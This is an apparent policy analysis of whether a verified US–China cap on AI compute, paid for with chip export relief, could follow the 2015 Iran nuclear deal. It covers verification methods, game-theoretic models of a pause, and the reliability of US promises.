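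In return, the United States would have to offer something it does not already sell to China. It could license Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, allow Chinese companies to rent more computing power abroad, or permit sales of chipmaking machines. Inspectors could add imported chips to China's total as they arrived. Chipmaking machines would be riskier for the United States, because they would let China produce chips that no American exporter had recorded. The most advanced machines come from ASML, a Dutch company, so the Dutch government would also have to agree.

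### Published plans

Most published plans would limit both the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the two countries. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Coalition members could not train any model with more than 10^24 operations, and would need approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the American lead in AI, which a cap on China alone would not do.

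Plan A, from the US forecasting group AI Futures Project, is also mutual. As summarised in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the two countries would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) discusses a weaker arrangement in which both governments declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them, but neither has to stop. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight detailed proposals and describes no cap that applies only to China.

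The closest idea is probably a suggestion in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) that if the United States could verify how buyers used exported chips, it could replace country-wide bans with narrower rules, and American companies could earn more. China would get chip relief in return for monitoring, but the monitoring would cover only the exported chips. China could still use chips designed by its own companies, such as Huawei, however it liked.

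Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the United States may not need an agreement, at least in the short term, if export controls and very strong security around its models preserve its lead. On that view, selling China more chips in return for a cap would weaken a policy that already works.

China would probably prefer a mutual plan to a one-sided cap, because a mutual plan would also slow the United States. Under a one-sided cap, China would fall further behind and get only chips or machines in return.

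### Chip sales in 2026

The United States has already loosened some of its controls without asking China for a cap. On 13 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule allowing case-by-case licences for H200s and similar chips. The next day, President Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on them. Each chip must be tested in a US laboratory before it goes to China, so the tariff works as an export fee.

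Under the rule, China can buy at most half as many of each chip as are sold for use in the United States. CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, about 85% of them to American customers, which would let China buy up to 850,000. Including a comparable AMD chip raised the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice China's expected output for the year. If BIS licensed every type of chip the rule allows, the total would be 2.3 million.

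This ceiling applies to what American companies sell and does not limit how many chips China may hold or what it may train with them. BIS can also approve sales above it. Exporters must certify that military-linked buyers will not have access to the chips, but CNAS considers this requirement almost unenforceable, since Chinese companies would have to report on their customers even when the Communist Party did not want them to.

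At first, China bought very few H200s. Customs officials reportedly told agents that the chips could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. In July a US official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that by mid-August ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, had each received about 10,000. Their combined total of about 20,000 was roughly 2% of the number CNAS thought China could buy.

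Sales then grew before stopping. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its third quarter, but said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company also left such sales out of its forecast. Three days later the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China, which fits the forecast better than the $2.4 billion in sales.

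China seems less interested in chip relief than it was. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to China's drive for self-sufficiency, and James reports that domestic chips have taken over the Chinese market. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Even if he is right, the Chinese government can still prefer slower domestic chips because the United States cannot cut off their supply. CNAS adds that restricting imports protects demand for Huawei's products and gives China something to bargain with.

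In November the United States tightened its controls on rented computing with a rule that BIS (2026) said would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round chip export restrictions. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that foreign data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements. The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

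Congress may go further. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips, having the Commerce Department track chips after export, and pressing the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on equipment. If Congress could review each licence, a president would find it harder to deliver the relief promised in a compute deal.

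### The Trump–Xi summits

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 without agreeing on any limit on compute. In May they agreed to resume government talks on AI, but the discussions did not cover chip controls, according to MLex.

Xi spent three days in Washington in September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs. They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, that was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

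The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He also said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the military pledge would work.

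These agreements could make a crisis less dangerous, and regular talks would give the two governments a place to discuss a compute limit. But the governments have so far kept AI safety and chip sales separate, and a compute deal would have to trade one for the other. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

A limit on enrichment keeps its meaning over time because a bomb will take as much separative work in 2031 as it did in 2015. Better centrifuges do that work faster, but inspectors can see which model a plant uses.

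The computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, as researchers find better training methods and data. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If China could train with 10^26 operations under a fixed cap, then after two years a run of that size would achieve what now takes

10^26 × 6² = 3.6 × 10^27 operations.

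To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap every year:

| Years from now | What a run of 10^26 operations would be worth today | Cap needed to keep capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

An IR-6 centrifuge does almost six times the work of an IR-1, and Iran took many years to develop it. AI developers get a similar gain in efficiency every year, without installing anything an inspector could see. If the work needed for a bomb had fallen about sixfold each year, Iran's breakout time would have shrunk from a year to about 10 days by the end of the deal's second year.

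The sixfold figure is only an estimate. If efficiency rose threefold a year instead, a run of 10^26 operations after two years would achieve what took 9 × 10^26 at the start. A capped country might also discover fewer improvements itself, because researchers need compute to test ideas. But it could still adopt methods that American companies published or failed to keep secret.

A cap of 10^26 operations might also be too high from the start. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A Chinese company could therefore keep to such a cap and still train a model with as much compute as some of the best American ones. But Kaplan also called compute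 "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This favours capping chips as well as training runs, because a limit on chips also restricts experiments.

Scher and colleagues recognise the problem. They note that training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two well-known models, took only four to five times their proposed limit of 10^24 operations. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers could match those models within the limit in about a year. Scher and colleagues' plan therefore lets the parties change the thresholds and restricts research into better algorithms. Daley adds that a model can gain abilities without new training by using more computation to reason about each answer.

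Iran accepted strict limits in the 2015 deal partly because they would loosen after some years. A compute cap would have to become stricter over time to keep the same effect, so China would be agreeing to ever smaller training runs while American companies' runs could grow.

### Gan's model of a shrinking response window

Even if both countries stopped developing stronger AI, the time available to respond to cheating would shrink. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a mutual pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop improving their AI models but continue safety research, while their stocks of compute keep doubling every six months.

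The follower can advance through its own research or through diffusion, which means picking up the leader's methods. Diffusion accounts for 81% of its progress at the start but slows as the follower approaches the leader, so the follower would need 12 months rather than six to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But a secret programme could use more compute the longer the pause lasts. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

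Gan then asks whether both countries would choose to comply. He gives each possible outcome a value, which is the same for either country:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

Suppose that monitors detect cheating at an average rate of m findings a month, and that the other country can respond effectively within a window of w months. The cheater escapes detection during the window with probability e^(−mw) and gains 3.2. Otherwise the other country resumes development, and both are left with 1.0. Cheating does not pay if

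2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)),

which requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring.

Monitoring that yields m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will accept monitoring that yields more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. The shortest workable window is therefore 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months once the pause has lasted 18.9 months. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

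Gan considers two separate ways to extend the agreement:

| Change | Shortest workable window | Last month when both would cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research, verifiably | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes a joint pause less risky, and so more valuable. In the last case, the limit is the planned end of the pause at 36 months. By month 31.8, too little of the pause remains for a cheater to catch up before the leader resumes. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree. If responding took two months, the baseline would fall from 18.9 months to 10.9.

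The exact dates mean little, because Gan chose the values for illustration and says no evidence guides some of them. He also assumes that being overtaken during the pause would be decisive. When he uses the much higher risk of catastrophe from the scenario behind his model, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Even where monitoring is good enough to deter cheating, an attempt would still succeed 68% of the time. The general result is more persuasive: if compute keeps growing, an inspection system that was fast enough at the start will eventually be too slow.

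In Gan's table, the worst outcome for a country is to pause while the other side advances, and a Chinese cap combined with unlimited American development comes close to that. Pausing alone would give China a payoff of 0.6 instead of the 1.0 it could expect from a race, so the chip relief would have to be worth at least 0.4 to China, plus enough to offset the burden of monitoring. A cap is milder than a full pause, so China would need less relief. The American payoff would rise from 1.0 towards 3.2, so the United States would have a strong reason to offer the relief.

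In the model, limiting chips also delays the follower less than improving security does. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. Giving the follower as much compute as the leader cuts the time to 4.4 months. If chip relief increased China's total computing power, it would shorten the warning that the cap was meant to provide.

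### How inspectors could check a cap

To verify a cap on chips, inspectors would have to know how many chips China has and where they are. For a cap on training runs, they would also have to know what the chips are computing. The methods differ greatly in how soon governments could use them:

| Method | What it would show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | How many chips a declared site holds | Usable now, with access | Hidden sites and fake equipment |
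| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where each chip is | About a year | Stolen keys and chips that lack the feature |
| Inspected data centres | Whether chips stay on site and what they are connected to | Usable now, with access | Needs frequent or constant access |
| Workload records | What the chips computed | Partly ready, if operators cooperate | False or incomplete records |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations each chip performed | Years away | Tampering |

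An inventory needs a reliable first count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners. Epoch located the buildings that house only 15% of the world total, though it looked only for large data centres. Inspectors in China would therefore have to rely heavily on the government's declaration.

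To keep the count accurate, inspectors would have to track every new chip from the factory. Tracking is easier because few companies can make the necessary parts. Only three produce the fast memory that AI chips use, for instance. But buyers can hide their identity. CNAS notes that Huawei probably used another Chinese firm, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC.

Inspectors can also mistake dummy servers for real ones. In 2026 US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China and leaving behind dummy servers with real-looking serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, therefore recommend that inspectors test whether the machines work and inspect the labels for tampering. They also suggest asking a buyer to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice.

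Trusted servers can check a chip's location by timing its replies to their messages. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Avellar and Grunewald think governments could introduce such checks within about a year at fairly low cost. However, each chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The checks would also miss Chinese-made chips unless their designers added the feature.

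Checking what the chips do is harder. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records all its work and inspectors verify enough of it to show that too little time remains for a forbidden run. Inspectors could repeat some of the recorded work on computers that both countries trust. A million H200s running at 40% of full speed for 100 days can perform about 3.5 × 10^27 operations, so inspectors would have to account for more than 97% of the total to rule out a hidden run of 10^26 operations.

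Inspectors could instead make a forbidden run physically difficult, for example by letting groups of 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with other groups. The chips could still answer users' questions, but could not efficiently train a large model together. The welded pipes on Iran's research centrifuges similarly let Iran test the machines without collecting enriched uranium. Scher and Thiergart think limiting data exchange this way would require only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access.

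Other technical methods are less mature. According to Ansari, software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has tested it systematically against deception. Tamper-resistant counters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari concludes that the methods most useful for a treaty are also the least developed. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work could start soonest, though their value would depend on whether people were willing to talk and could do so safely.

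Hidden data centres would become a bigger problem as algorithms improved. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site just below that size would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, it could get the same result in eight days after two years. By then a government could also spread the work among several smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail.

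### What monitoring reveals

Better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach, because data that shows a country is complying can also expose its secrets. Daley's example is the test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspectors could help tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The two governments failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year still allowed underground tests.

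Inspectors in an AI data centre could learn how fast a country can assemble computing power, where its shortages are and which sites do military work. Even simple records might reveal how often a company runs experiments. As AI gets better at analysing such records, inspectors could detect more cheating, but also infer more that has nothing to do with cheating. Daley expects the inspected country to respond by sharing less. Its rival would then have more doubts and ask for more access, which would make the inspected country even more worried about spying.

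He proposes designing each check so that the inspected country can confirm what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. In principle, a company could use some cryptographic methods to prove that it had followed a rule without revealing its model or data. But Daley doubts that engineers can yet do this reliably against a determined government, and no technique can determine how much uncertainty a country should accept.

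This is a serious objection to a cap on training runs. Counting chips and checking their locations would reveal relatively little sensitive information, but it would not show what the chips were doing. The workload records that could show this are the ones China would most want to protect. In Daley's arrangement, both countries would at least give up some secrecy, whereas under a China-only cap, only Chinese companies would open their data centres.

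Gan's monitoring costs do not include this loss of secrecy. If exposing China's AI laboratories doubled the monitoring cost he assumes for China, even the mutual pause in his model would fail from the start.

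## Which lessons of the Iran deal apply to a compute cap

The argument from Iran to China needs four premises:

1. Iran, a proud country that called enrichment its right, accepted verified limits that bound nobody else, in return for sanctions relief.
2. China's position is similar enough to Iran's for the comparison to hold.
3. Looser US chip controls are worth enough to Beijing to pay for a cap on its computing power.
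4. Washington can make the relief last, and Beijing would believe that it will.

Iran did accept one-sided limits in exchange for sanctions relief, though the deal is a weaker precedent for a Chinese compute cap than it seems. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls it a fair trade that worked, and notes that three months before the US withdrew, Trump's own director of national intelligence judged that Iran was complying. But Iran accepted the limits to escape a worse position. The Security Council had ordered it to stop enriching uranium, and sanctions had cut its oil exports by more than half. The full exchange also lasted less than 28 months.

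China has signed a lopsided agreement with Trump before. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* describes the "Phase One" trade deal of January 2020, which contained over 50 pages of commitments, mostly made by China, on subjects such as technology transfer and intellectual property. So pride alone would not stop Beijing from promising more than it receives. But those commitments concerned trade rules, and none capped a technology that China considers strategic. The two governments also planned a second phase of talks, which never got going.

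### How far China resembles Iran

Iran's economy in 2015 was about 2% of the size of the American economy. China's is nearly two-thirds as large. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, borrows three tests of economic pressure from the political scientist William Norris. Iran before 2015 met them fairly well, and China does not:

| Pressure works if | Iran's oil and banking | China's chips |
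|---|---|---|
| The country applying it needs the trade less | Americans had almost no trade with Iran to lose | China controls about 70% of the world's rare earths, and several US chipmakers earned more there than at home |
| The target cannot easily go elsewhere | Few banks or oil buyers would risk US penalties | Chinese companies can buy slower chips from Huawei |
| The target can afford to give what is asked | Iran kept a smaller enrichment programme | Beijing has made self-sufficiency in advanced technology a national goal |

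The legal position differs even more. Iran had breached its safeguards agreement and was under a Security Council order. No treaty or UN resolution restricts Chinese computing power, and China could veto any resolution that tried to. Western governments could view the limits on Iran as a penalty for past misconduct, but a Chinese cap would only be a bargain. If the talks failed, Washington would have no breach to punish and no old UN sanctions to restore.

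A compute cap would also leave China further behind the United States each year, because American AI companies would keep advancing while it lasted. The Iran deal's limit of 5,060 centrifuges left Iran about as far behind as before. American enrichment did not hurt Iran, because the United States already had thousands of warheads and was not trying to outpace Iran's centrifuges.

Most of what made Iran willing to sign therefore does not apply to China. The exception is that China's leaders, like Iran's, want something the US government can grant or refuse, though it is unclear how badly they want it.

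### What chip relief is worth to Beijing

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, allows a rough estimate. The US research firm compares two American policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies rent computing power from the large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, Washington closes off rented computing, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium then estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have installed than Chinese firms could use:

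| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter policy | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If China's chipmakers do badly, the looser policy more than triples China's computing power relative to the American total by 2030, but if they do well, the increase is only about two-thirds. Beijing should therefore make large concessions for relief only if it doubts that its chipmakers will do well.

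There are grounds for doubt. The Hudson Institute, a US think-tank, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) notes that DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies say they are struggling to improve their models because they lack computing power.

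The Chinese government behaves as if it would rather wait for better domestic chips than rely on American ones. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that Chinese authorities know Huawei's chips are worse for training, but prefer a temporary gap to permanent dependence on the United States. Some Chinese scholars go further and distrust relief from export controls itself. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) argues that cutting off supply could speed up foreign substitutes, while selling limited numbers of weaker chips could keep other countries "in a long-term follower position".

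China can also win relief from US chip controls without accepting a cap. In 2025 the Trump administration justified sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, partly by arguing that Huawei would otherwise take the Chinese market. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* points out that if Washington loosens its controls whenever Chinese chips improve, Beijing has one more reason to support Huawei.

Chinese AI companies would probably value relief from chip export controls more than their government does, but the government would decide whether to accept a cap. In 2026 it discouraged purchases of a chip that Washington was willing to sell, which suggests that relief would not be enough to persuade it to accept a strict cap. That could change if Huawei's chip production fell short of expectations.

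### Paying for a cap in chips

Iran accepted nuclear limits in exchange for sanctions relief. It sold oil, ordered aircraft and recovered money from foreign banks, none of which gave it more centrifuges. Under a compute deal, the United States would give China compute, the same thing the deal is meant to limit.

An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose that China agrees to hold no more than 2 million chips, counted in H200 equivalents. It starts with 1.2 million and its factories add 300,000 a year. In return for the cap, the United States licenses another 250,000 a year and China buys them all. No chips wear out. The last column gives the time that China's whole stock, running at 40% of full speed, would need for a forbidden training run of 10^27 operations:

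| | Chips held without US deliveries | Chips held with US deliveries | Forbidden run, with deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 24 days |
| After 1 year | 1.5 million | 1.75 million | 17 days |
| After 2 years | 1.8 million | 2 million (cap) | 14 days |
| After 3 years | 2 million (cap) | 2 million (cap) | 14 days |

With the American deliveries, China reaches its cap after about 17 months instead of 32. The cap doesn't limit China before then, because it has room for every chip it can get. Once China reaches the cap, the relief is worth almost nothing to it, because it can install an American chip only by removing another chip. Its own factories would still be making 300,000 chips a year. Even if a tenth of the installed chips wore out each year, that would make room for only 200,000 new ones, and China could fill all of it with its own chips.

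American chips might still save electricity or break down less often, but a country trying to build up its own chipmakers would be unlikely to leave those chipmakers idle for such benefits. The parties could raise the cap to make room for more imports, though each increase would give up part of what the United States gained from the deal. Meanwhile, the warning time in the example falls from 24 days to 14 without any cheating. Gan finds a similar effect in his model of a mutual pause, where deterring a secret advance takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring if the follower has as much compute as the leader.

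The 2015 deal promised Iran one material that it also limited, the more highly enriched uranium for the Tehran research reactor. The other parties would send it only in small batches, and its finished form was awkward to use in a bomb. A compute deal could similarly supply chips that run models well but train them badly. Scher and Thiergart describe how chipmakers might combine firmware updates, better security and operating licences to restrict chips, even ones already made, to running finished models.

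The H20 was a crude version of this idea. Nvidia cut its computing power, which made it poor for training, and improved its memory, which suited it to running models for users. But Rhodium Group warned in 2025 that capacity for running models was the more urgent shortage in China, because the government wanted AI throughout its factories and logistics. Restricted chips could therefore be a valuable concession to China, and American critics would object to them for that reason.

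Washington could avoid the problem by offering something else in return, such as lower tariffs. The exchange would then more closely resemble the one with Iran. It would also tie a dispute over AI to trade concessions that both governments use for other purposes.

### Who would hold the leverage

Iran's first steps in 2016 included some that were slow to undo, while the United States paid with permissions that a president could cancel. Chip sales would reverse part of this. Washington could not take back a chip in a Chinese data centre, but Beijing could turn inspectors away the next morning. The balance would shift as the deliveries went on:

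| Stage | What Washington could still withhold | What Beijing could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first delivery | All the chips | Its declaration, access for inspectors and the cap itself |
| During the deliveries | Later chips, repairs, software updates and rented computing | Access and compliance |
| Once China reaches the cap | Repairs, updates and rented computing | Access and compliance, with a larger stock of chips |

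In the invented example, the United States would have handed over about 364,000 chips by the time China reached its cap. If China then left the deal, it would keep all of them. American officials would worry about that loss, much as Iran worried in 2015 about giving up its uranium.

Chipmaking machines would leave the seller with more influence, because they need regular servicing and spare parts. In 2025, according to Rhodium Group, US officials were considering rules to force Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions on servicing machines at advanced Chinese plants. Rented computing leaves the seller with the most influence, since the owner of a data centre can close a customer's account.

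Dependence on American chips would give Washington leverage over Beijing, so Beijing has a reason to limit it. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack". If the Chinese government took him at his word, it would keep buying from Huawei during the deal so that it could survive an American withdrawal. China would then lose less if relief ended, which would weaken Washington's threat to end it.

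China also has economic leverage that Iran lacked in 2018. When it restricted export licences for rare earths and magnets in 2025, it threatened production lines around the world. Rhodium Group saw the later US decision to allow H20 chip sales to China as an implicit admission that such pressure worked. Iran gained comparable leverage only in 2026, when it restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

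### What Beijing could learn from 2018

China was a party to the 2015 deal and lost out when the United States withdrew. Its foreign ministry expressed regret the next day and called on the other parties to keep the agreement. Chinese officials have since repeatedly blamed the withdrawal for the nuclear crisis. Wasil and colleagues record that China and Russia continued to support the deal after the United States left. China's state oil company, CNPC, took over Total's share of an Iranian gas project after the French company abandoned it, but also pulled out in 2019.

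On 9 May 2018, the day after Trump's announcement, the Chinese telecoms company ZTE said it had stopped its main operations. In April the United States had barred American companies from selling it chips and other products, because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. Trump then decided to rescue the company, and the United States lifted the ban in July after ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty.

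A Chinese planner could conclude from that spring that an American president may cancel relief even if the other side has kept its promises, and that a large company that relies on American components can stop operating within a month. This is an inference, since no senior Chinese official appears to have publicly applied the Iranian case to AI chips, but it fits Beijing's policy since then.

The record on chips gives China more direct evidence:

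| Date | US decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| 9 April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules |
| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia announces assurances that it will receive H20 licences |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces sales of the H200, for a 25% share of the revenue |
| 13 January 2026 | Rule allowing case-by-case licences for the H200 |
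| 16 November 2026 | New restrictions on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The US reversed its policy on the H20 chip within 96 days, under the same president. Officials also disagreed about the reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate that the US would not trade chips for rare earths, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later suggested that it had.

The November rule came three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), an agency report based on CNN's reporting, the Commerce Department had resisted the rule for some time and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Trump explained the quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick by saying that one of them "wants to be friendly with China" and the other "wants to have a blow-up". A foreign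 government therefore has to ask which of the two would be in charge of its licences in a year.

Scholars at Fudan University made a similar point about the May 2026 summit. They saw the inconsistent American statements on chips as a sign that the United States was torn between keeping its technological lead and keeping access to foreign markets. That seems right, and this ambivalence is a worse problem for Beijing than plain hostility because no negotiator can remove it.

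A Democratic president might be no more reliable. Brookings reports that when Trump announced the H200 sales, Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts" and said the United States was giving away its advantage. So the relief could end with an election, as it did for Iran, or between elections.

On the other hand, China can punish the United States for breaking a promise. Trump defended the delay in acting against Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, by saying that earlier action might have caused a "blow-up" with Beijing. No American official seems to have hesitated in that way over Iran's reaction in 2018. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that China promised "necessary measures" when the November rule appeared, as a deadline for a minerals agreement approached. Fear of retaliation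 slowed the tightening of chip controls but did not prevent it.

It is therefore doubtful that Washington can make relief last, though less so than it was for Iran. Any protection China has comes from its own exports, and a clause in an agreement would add little.

### What could take the place of the right to enrich

The 2015 text called Iran's limits voluntary, affirmed its right to nuclear energy and promised that its nuclear program would later be treated like any other non-nuclear-weapon state's. Iran's leaders could defend those terms at home. China's leaders would need similar language, and they could take it from their own Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping presented in October 2023. It states that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use" AI, and it opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of the technology.

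An agreement could affirm China's right to develop AI and describe the cap as a voluntary Chinese measure. The United States would concede little, because no law forbids China from developing AI. Similar wording helped the 2015 deal pass in Tehran.

But Iran could also point to the centrifuges still spinning at Natanz as something it had kept. China would want visible achievements too, such as a growing chip industry or an equal say in the body that supervised the deal. It is already building institutions of its own. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that in July 2026 the World AI Conference recorded an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

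Inspections would be harder to present as a success. The Fudan paper objected to a draft US rule under which American officials might have entered foreign data centres to examine servers and logs, arguing that this would challenge the host country's judicial sovereignty and turn its infrastructure into an American "enclave". The paper was discussing Europe and South-East Asia, and the draft never took effect, but Chinese officials would have at least as much reason to object to such visits in China. Iran's deal offers some help, since it relied on an international agency for inspections and let Iran refuse American inspectors.

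An expiry date would let Beijing tell its public that the restriction was temporary. Iran's limits were due to loosen over time, but a compute cap that the parties kept lowering to offset better algorithms would be strictest in its last year. It would then expire just when it mattered most to the United States. An agreement of two or three years might still suit both governments if they treated it as a trial.

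How Beijing responds to a proposal also depends on what comes with it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development and for Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry dismissed it in those terms. A cap that came with relief from chip export controls would avoid that objection, but it would still face another. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will refuse any deal that puts it permanently in second place.

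### Instalments, rented computing and snapback

**Instalments.** Under the interim accord of 2013, Iran received monthly payments while it maintained a freeze. Washington could similarly release chips each quarter, after inspectors had confirmed China's total. This would limit the loss from any one breach, though China would keep the chips it had already received. Chips also have an advantage over sanctions relief because both governments can count them, but the two would have to agree on what to count. If the United States issued licences and China then told its companies not to buy, as it did with the H200 in 2026, each could accuse the other of failing to deliver. The deal should therefore be based on the number of chips that American companies offer at an agreed price, and let China decide how many to buy.

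**Rented computing.** In return for a cap, Washington could let Chinese companies rent chips in data centres run by American firms. The operators would know how many chips each customer was using, which would help with verification, and could cut off customers who broke the rules. Rhodium Group thinks this makes sense only if Washington also closes smuggling routes and stops unregulated rentals. For China, it would be the least secure concession, because its companies would be running their models on a rival's machines and Washington can restrict access quickly, as the November 2026 rule showed.

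The United States could also sell chips that stop working unless their operating licence is renewed, which would make them revocable after delivery. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines chips with a built-in security processor that could enforce such rules. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit deliberate flaws in the licensing mechanism to restrict the other's chips. One remedy is to put two processors in every device, one from each side, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Both sides would still need to trust the casing that protects the comparison, or nest several casings made by different blocs.

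China would probably refuse any chip that Washington could switch off alone. Its internet regulator already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. If both governments had to approve a shutdown, China could block one after its own breach, so the licence would have to lapse unless renewed. But a US president could then shut the chips down by not renewing it, just as a president could end Iran's sanctions relief by letting waivers expire.

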